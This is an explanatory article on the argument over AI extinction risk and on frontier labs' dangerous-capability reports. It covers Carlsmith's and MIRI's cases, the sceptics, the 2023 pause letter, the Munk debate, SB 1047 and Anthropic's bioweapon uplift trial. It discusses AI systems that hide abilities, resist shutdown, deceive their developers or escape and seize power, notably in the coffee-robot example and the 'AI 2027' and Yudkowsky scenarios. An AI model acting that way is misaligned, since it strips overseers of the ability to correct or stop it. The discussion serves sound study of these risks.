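# AI developers' own warnings, the argument over AI doom, and opinion on extinction risk

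## What is the argument about AI doom, and who are the two sides?

AI doom means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by artificial intelligence. Researchers, philosophers and technology executives have argued for more than a decade over how likely it is. People who think it likely enough to be a main concern are known, often mockingly, as "doomers". Sceptics think AI doom is very unlikely, far off, or the wrong way to think about AI's dangers. Many sceptics still worry a good deal about other dangers from AI, such as misinformation, loss of privacy or biased decisions.

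The two sides differ widely on how likely AI doom is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0 per cent from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, about 50 per cent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and almost 100 per cent from the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also describes two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they cannot. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fall between these camps. In interviews they have given figures of roughly 10 to 25 per cent, but their companies keep building AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

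### The case for doom, step by step

The argument has several versions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote one of the most careful while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A much more pessimistic one is MIRI's *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded; Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argued the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reduced to what these versions share, the argument goes like this:

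1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability in the things that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
3. A capable system with some other goal has reasons to gain resources and to avoid being switched off.
4. Humans might then be unable to correct it.

To support the claim about ability, MIRI points out that there is no reason to think AI will stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and within a year, AI went from never beating a professional at the board game Go to never losing to one. Many versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little or no human help, so each gain may speed up the next. Carlsmith relies on this less. His version requires systems that outperform the best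 humans at some tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and represent reasonably accurately how gaining power would affect those plans.

The claim about goals comes from how developers build these systems. Engineers set up a learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing a modern model's goals into it line by line. They can check only its behaviour, and more than one goal could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected for reproduction and left humans with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food.

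Developers could give a system the wrong goal, as King Midas did when he wished for gold, or they could choose a good goal and get a system that pursues something else. The first problem is called outer alignment and the second inner alignment, which MIRI considers more fundamental. On this view, good behavior in the laboratory would be weak evidence of how a system would behave outside it, because its situation changes once it has a chance to take over.

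The next claim, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would tend to share certain intermediate ones, because staying in operation, holding resources and keeping their present goals help with almost any task. A system would not need a survival instinct or malice to pursue these intermediate goals. It would have a reason to avoid being switched off, for example, because it can't finish its task once it is off. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win.

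People disagree about how much this shows. The argument for AI doom requires that AI systems would actually seek power, and enough of it to disempower humanity. This is a stronger claim than that more power would be useful for most goals, which is easy to grant. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, examines the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and concludes that none of them establishes the stronger claim.

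If such a system did seek power, and its objectives conflicted with those of the people trying to contain it, it would work strategically against them. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to contain but is not trying to spread. The system might also hide its abilities until people could no longer stop it, which is why MIRI doubts that developers could learn from their mistakes in the usual way.

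Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises. By 2070, (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant systems; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars; (5) this escalates until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential. He assigns each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies them to estimate the risk of catastrophe. His estimate was about 5 per cent in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 per cent the following year.

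Multiplying probabilities like this makes the result very sensitive to the inputs. Someone who gives each of the six premises 80 per cent gets about 26 per cent overall, while someone who gives each 60 per cent gets just under 5 per cent, even though both think every premise is more likely than not.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify four main ways humanity might survive: a scientific barrier prevents AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people can reliably detect and disable systems without such goals. Doom requires all four to fail. If each had an even chance of holding once the others had failed, the risk would be one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. To get the risk below 1 per cent, each would need more than a two-in-three chance of holding. They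 conclude that ruling out significant risk takes unreasonable confidence. But they deliberately place the burden of proof on the sceptic, and they look ahead a few thousand years, over which a scientific barrier is far harder to defend than over a few decades.

### Misuse, loss of control, and how bad is "doom"

Everything so far concerns loss of control, in which AI systems cause harm by acting against the intentions of the people who run them. People can also cause harm by misusing AI. This does not require the system to have wayward goals or a drive for power, because it does what its user asks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Someone can therefore reject the four steps entirely and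 still think AI might help a small group kill a very large number of people.

Some events fit neither label well. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which all or almost all humans die into five groups, according to who intended the deaths: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or no one.

Some critics go further and say that human carelessness and malice are the real problem, so takeover scenarios deserve little separate attention. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human failings would reduce many of the risks. But they object that if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the claim is trivially true and gives no guidance about which failings to work on. Identifying those failings may require studying takeover scenarios.

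The word "doom" also covers very different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. They count only the first three as failing to survive. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to speak only of extinction. Carlsmith includes permanent disempowerment, whether or not anybody dies. So a future in which machines govern and people live comfortably could be a catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition and survival by Cappelen and colleagues'.

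### Where the sceptics part company with the argument

Some sceptics reject the argument's first step, that current methods will produce AI capable enough to be dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues collect their reasons: planning may not emerge from making language models larger, human-written training data may run short, and intelligence may be a set of separate skills, with no single scale on which a machine could be "super". The point about planning is weaker now that AI agents automate software tasks that take hours, a change that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates to 2025. Even without superintelligence, millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy might pose the same danger.

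Another kind expects very capable systems and thinks people can keep them under control. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool, argue that keeping control of it requires no technical breakthrough or drastic policy, and expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. They do not extend this view to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived, so they partly agree with those who doubt AI will become that capable.

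Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute disputes the claim about goals. She does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. MIRI replies that a system could pass an ethics test without holding the values it describes.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the imagined doomsday computer is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues expand this into a series of checkpoints at which humans could step in. Before such a system could cause catastrophe, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, grant it access to weapons, and lose the ability to shut it down. But most of these checkpoints, they argue, come after superintelligence exists, and a system that can out-plan and out-persuade the people overseeing it may get past them. The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build the system,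 and on that Pinker's advice is surprisingly close to MIRI's, which is to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide.

Another group, which also includes Narayanan and Kapoor, expects change to come slowly enough for people to correct what goes wrong. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that each has its own speed limit, and they expect large economic and social effects to take decades. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, concedes more than they do in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He grants that superintelligence is possible and that its goals might be wrong, but denies that extinction follows. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes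 a long time, and that nobody, however clever, could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being noticed.

MIRI agrees that experiments and construction would slow down even a very fast thinker, but it expects a superintelligence to avoid much of the delay by using simulation and very small machines or engineered microbes. Kaveh's objection is strongest against scenarios set only a few years from now, and it applies more to extinction than to disempowerment. It is also weaker against Carlsmith's version of the argument, which relies little on sudden change. Gradual change helps only if somebody notices the error while they can still fix it.

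The last group objects to the discussion of extinction itself. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru argues that it diverts attention from harms that AI is doing now. The technology critic Paris Marx calls it a "science fictional storyline" (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). A person can hold this view without rejecting any particular step in the argument, though many who hold it also find the steps far-fetched.

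Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that concern about catastrophic risk diverts attention from present problems, and found little. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs are real. Their evidence is a handful of examples, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development. Whether a warning crowds out other concerns also doesn't affect whether it is true.

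### What a P(doom) figure means

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability of AI doom. It measures strength of belief, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. People arrive at a figure by weighing how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, and how well governments will respond.

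A figure such as "10 per cent" therefore means little without an outcome and a date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10 per cent, as Wennerberg reports. Carlsmith's revised figure was also "more than 10 per cent", but it ran to 2070, included disempowerment without death, and covered only one route to catastrophe. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, also quoted by Wennerberg, gave "maybe 20%" for a single year. His estimate covered a shorter period but a much broader outcome, in which AI misalignment prevents people from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war.

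The same percentage can describe very different risks, depending on the period it covers. A steady risk of 10 per cent per decade adds up to about 54 per cent by 2100. An estimate of 10 per cent by 2100 implies an average yearly risk roughly one-seventh as high.

Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90 per cent, assuming governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. Hinton has given at least two estimates. He said he would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024, he put the risk of "the existential threat" at "more than 50%", without giving a time frame. A list that records him at 50 per cent omits the 10 per cent estimate.

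### The labs' own terms

Frontier labs' safety policies mostly concern dangerous capabilities, a narrower subject than doom. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's framework has numbered levels, and MIRI quotes a threshold associated with the fourth, which is AI "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down" indefinitely. That is close to the danger described in the argument for doom, whereas a threshold for help with biological weapons mainly concerns misuse.

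A system card is a report that a lab publishes alongside a model, describing the model's tests, abilities and risks. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute, as Apollo Research did to OpenAI's card for o1-preview in 2024. A system card needs careful reading, because a test may show that a model can break into a computer without showing whether it ever would against its developers' wishes.

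## How did the argument run before the labs' warnings of 2026?

In 2014, the argument over AI doom mostly involved some philosophers and a few small institutes. By the end of 2025, it also involved the heads of the frontier labs, the California legislature and many general readers.

### *Superintelligence* and overpopulation on Mars

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the first widely read case for AI doom in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, a claim philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. In the best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the planet, including its people, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Bostrom also warned that such a machine might behave well until its makers could no longer switch it off, and he took seriously the possibility that recursive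 self-improvement would put it ahead of everyone else within days.

Few people worked on the problem. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, was about five times their combined annual budgets.

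Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the reply that people remembered. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from the systems that engineers were shipping to machines that might wipe out humanity. Soon afterwards he told a San Francisco conference that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Ng also made the comparison in writing, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, where he pointed out that we haven't even landed on the planet yet.

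Ng's joke about Mars makes two claims, that the danger is remote and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, rejected both. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compared the situation to one in which people were already planning to move the human race to Mars without asking what it would breathe there. Nobody could settle the question of timing in 2016, but part of Ng's case did not address Bostrom's argument. Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he saw no clear path to sentient AI and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years. Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that has goals and can plan, whether or not it feels anything.

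### Would a machine seek power?

In 2019 the argument turned from timelines to motives. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. They said that evolution gave some social animals this urge, but that AI did not evolve and so would lack it unless someone built it in.

Russell objected in the long Facebook discussion that followed, which a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button,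 so it presses the button however small *p* is.

LeCun answered that nobody competent would build that robot. In the example, a designer would add a penalty for harming people, and once the penalty exceeds *p* the robot leaves the button alone. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective and no safeguards. He argued that engineers could add new terms to the objective when something unforeseen went wrong, and that if this failed too, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power. Zador compared killing the human to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 by choosing 642 and −638, a valid but unnatural solution.

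Russell replied that people put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time. LeCun supplied an example when he said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He saw this as a company noticing a bad side effect and correcting it, while Russell saw a capable company that had given the wrong objective to a system reaching billions of people. The episode supports both readings, and the remaining disagreement is over whether the correction would still come in time with a much more capable machine.

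Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award in computing with LeCun and Hinton, tried to sum up. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem and Russell was not. Bengio didn't expect such machines soon and worried at least as much about a greedy or foolish person unleashing one. LeCun ended by listing points he thought everyone might agree on, chiefly that designers can't foresee every effect of an objective and must be able to change it. He still saw little risk of anyone accidentally building a machine that was powerful, badly designed and impossible to modify.

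*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment, calls the thread a valuable historical record but says it probably changed few minds. Russell's arithmetic holds for a machine that maximises a fixed reward, but it does not show whether training produces such machines. LeCun's safeguards assume that engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, which fits poorly with the language models that came later, because nobody writes down their goals.

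### March to June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Eight days later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The signatories wanted the pause used to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They were worried about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell and Musk.

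The first footnote of the letter calling for an AI pause cited a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title describes language models as systems that string together probable words without understanding them. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but rejected its talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language inflates what the systems can do and makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text. They wanted attention on the companies, which they accused of exploiting workers and concentrating power. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru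 founded, traces the harms to the people and corporations that deploy AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter made a similar argument in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that citing a paper means claiming its support for one sentence, not for a whole letter, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, objected to the use of her work, but her own paper had argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war without coming near human-level intelligence. Margaret Mitchell also said it was unclear which systems would count as "more powerful than GPT-4", but no lab paused, so nobody had to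 decide.

On 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google after more than a decade. He had done as much as anyone to make neural networks work, so his warnings were much harder to dismiss than those of a philosopher or a billionaire. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that Hinton regretted his life's work because it is hard to keep bad actors from misusing it. Hinton used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he told the New York Times, "Obviously, I no longer think that" (quoted in The MilSource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?*, 2023). He added that Google had acted responsibly. LeCun, an old friend, attributed Hinton's change of view to his shorter forecast, and said that others had long thought about the same consequences and disagreed that intelligent machines would want to dominate.

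Four weeks later Hinton's name headed the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The single-sentence statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority to reduce, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people in the field had signed by the day of its release, 30 May, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of three frontier labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day, noted that nobody from the leadership of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

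A sentence that short could attract people who agreed on little else. The signatories gave no probability or date, didn't explain how extinction would happen, and proposed no policy. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) allowed that the risk might exist but gave more weight to the danger that AI would harm society the way social media had. An essay in Scientific American listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by algorithm as the real threat.

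### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the two sides met in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. (Melanie Mitchell is a different person from Margaret Mitchell of the stochastic parrots paper.) The Hub (2023) published interviews that the moderator recorded with all four beforehand.

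LeCun called AI safety an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, and thought it was as premature to work on as turbojet safety was in 1930. He said that if developers found they could not make a system safe, they would not build it, just as governments gave up on nuclear-powered cars. He conceded that language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who believed they would reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger would have reason to worry. He did not believe this, and bet that such models would disappear within five years, by mid-2028. At the end of 2025, the leading systems were still language models of this type.

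Melanie Mitchell was more sceptical. She regarded AI systems as tools with no desires, and thought the many layers of a complex society would absorb a sudden shock. The only scenario she found at all plausible was a malicious person using AI, and she doubted that AI gave such a person any special new power. She also criticised the evidence. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker and lied to get past a test meant to block bots, but by her account a person had typed in every step and had suggested hiring the worker.

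Since the Facebook thread, Bengio had come to think that AI smarter than people could be a few years away. He argued that even 20 years would be a short time to prepare, given how slowly governments had acted on climate change. Tegmark added another route to extinction besides misuse and an AI with the wrong goal. Companies, armies and governments that handed their decisions to machines might outcompete those that did not, until people were neither in control nor needed. LeCun's turbojet comparison does not address this possibility, because it could happen even if every machine worked exactly as its owner wished.

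Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64 to 36. The organiser's page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023), awards the win to LeCun and Mitchell on that three-point swing. The swing is very thin evidence because, as von Wendt explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email from an unknown number of people. Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, but many more people could have switched in both directions and still produced a net shift of three points. At the start, 92 per cent of those present had said they were open to changing their minds.

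Von Wendt, who favoured the motion, thought that LeCun may have gained from sounding moderate compared with Mitchell. *Munk AI debate*, another analysis from that side, finds five ways in which the speakers talked past each other. The motion encouraged this because it referred to a threat without specifying how probable a threat had to be.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the argument turned to SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose failures led to disaster. The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such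 as a biological weapons attack or an attack on critical infrastructure.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported the bill. LeCun, Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, warning that it would punish researchers for what others did with their models and damage open-source AI, whose developers cannot shut down copies others have downloaded. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that such rules belonged in federal law and that a state law would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after the legislature made many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies publicly backed the bill, some against their employers' position.

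California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whatever their use, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not dismiss catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The main dispute, over whether a developer should be answerable for a catastrophe before one has happened, remained unresolved.

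### Three accounts from 2025

Much of the earlier argument had been about single claims, but in 2025 three groups of authors each set out a full picture of the future.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April. They base their view of AI as a controllable tool that spreads over decades largely on history. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and organisation around it. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly in safety-critical fields. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

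They answered the doom argument by distinguishing capability from power. They accepted that AI would probably keep getting more capable without limit, but argued that what matters is whether people let it acquire the power to do catastrophic damage. To prevent that, they would rely less on giving systems the right values than on methods from engineering and computer security, such as granting each system only the access its task requires. They made testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They recommended policies that build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks, and warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They left military AI out of the analysis, a large omission given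 how often doom scenarios involve weapons.

Also in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. By the autumn, staff have evidence that their best system is deceiving them. The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing because it fears China, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows down, goes back to a system whose reasoning people can read, and gets a superintelligence that obeys, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

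The two accounts disagree about where the danger lies. In "AI 2027" the decisive events happen inside one company, before the slow process of adoption has properly begun. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) addressed this difference in September, when they restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also observed that Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2021 had been eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its effects on society. Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the scenario had called 2027 the single most likely year, with later dates quite possible, but by November he was saying "around 2030". That month he and two co-authors published a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor.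 They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do practically everything people can, and that such a system, if it came soon, would not be normal at all. They still disagreed about how likely it was to come soon. Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their view in 2026.

Yudkowsky and Soares offered neither probabilities nor alternative endings. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They based this on the arguments about training and goals that MIRI had made for years, and added an invented story of a model that escapes, gathers resources in secret and wins. They declined to predict how a real superintelligence would win, arguing that someone facing a far better chess player can predict the defeat but not the moves. They proposed an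 international treaty banning further progress, with governments monitoring even fairly small clusters of advanced chips and ready to bomb a rogue data centre as a last resort.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended it. Some reviewers praised its clarity, but the New York Times' critic found it exasperating. The stronger objections came from people who already took the risk seriously. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can repeatedly test and retrain a model in ways evolution could not. He also thought the argument depended too heavily on a sudden leap from manageable systems to unbeatable ones. If ability rises gradually, he argued, developers can practice on systems that can't yet kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that even if progress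 is gradual, people will face a test they have never taken before when the first system able to defeat them arrives.

### How the charge of self-interest arose

Before the labs issued their own warnings, some people already suspected that talk of doom served someone's interests. In 2017 Ng told his Stanford audience that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" a more serious problem, the loss of jobs. When OpenAI decided in 2019 to release GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse, some researchers suspected a publicity stunt.

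The charge that AI developers' warnings were self-serving became common in 2023, when the people giving the warnings were also selling the product. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day of the extinction statement, asked why anyone would keep improving a technology that caused them such fear. Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and bias. In an interview before the Munk Debate, Melanie Mitchell said it is "great marketing" to claim that your system could destroy humanity, since only a very powerful product could.

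Others suspected commercial motives. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023) objects that a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would halt OpenAI's progress while its rivals, some of whose staff had signed the pause letter, caught up. Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow a competitor "hilarious" and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Altman had told the US Senate in May that the government should license the most powerful models. By October, both Ng and LeCun were accusing large AI companies of stoking fear of extinction to obtain rules that smaller and open-source competitors could not afford to follow.

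The fight over SB 1047 gave each side evidence against the other. People who thought the lab heads were sincere had trouble explaining why OpenAI opposed a bill about the catastrophes its chief executive had warned of. But most of the companies fought the regulation, which was also hard to reconcile with the view that their warnings were a bid for it. In 2025 the science writer Adam Becker, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares for the Atlantic, extended the criticism of the labs' warnings to authors who weren't selling AI. He argued that even people who sincerely warn of an all-powerful machine spread the industry's own story about what it is building.

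## What dangerous capabilities have the labs reported in their own models?

The labs' formal reports mostly concern their models' ability to help people make biological weapons and to break into computer systems. In some cases a lab found that its model had a dangerous ability, while in others it only failed to rule one out.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The company published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released larger versions one at a time, and released the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

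After newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator, GPT-2, that was too dangerous to release, many researchers laughed, and academics joked online that they too had made breakthroughs they dared not publish. Others complained that OpenAI was winning headlines for a model nobody outside the company could check. In 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was harmless but the original concern was reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what it had built. The company had published no threshold for holding a model back, so outsiders had no standard by which to judge its decision.

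### How a test result becomes a safeguard

Safety frameworks supply such a standard, at least in principle. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

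In the version of Anthropic's policy that applied in 2025, each threshold described an ability, such as giving significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Staff tested each new model against the thresholds, and stronger safeguards became compulsory if the model reached one. Anthropic explained that they were also compulsory if staff had not yet determined that the model was far enough below a threshold, so uncertainty alone could trigger them. Deployment safeguards made it harder for users to get dangerous help, and security safeguards made it harder for thieves to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

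OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats, according to the definition BGR quotes. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* reported that OpenAI promised not to release a High model without strong protections. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

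Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. The company runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one, which leaves time for closer testing and planning. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the alert for models' ability to help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

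Anthropic has also distinguished two kinds of test for dangerous abilities. A model that fails a fairly easy "rule-out" test probably lacks the ability, while one that passes a much harder "rule-in" test probably has it. Claude Opus 4 fell in between, passing the first kind but not the second.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard when it released Claude Opus 4. The model's system card describes Anthropic's most direct test, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

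The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent. People with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, and people with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent. Anthropic calls the ratio of each group's score to the internet-only score "uplift", and it was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because it was too close. That was sensible with groups this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of about 2.86, which is above the lower threshold.

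The upper cutoff was a stranger choice, because no score could reach it. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent, and five times that is 125 per cent. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required 105 per cent if it means a difference between scores. Given the internet-only group's score, the trial could reassure Anthropic or leave the question open, but it could not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

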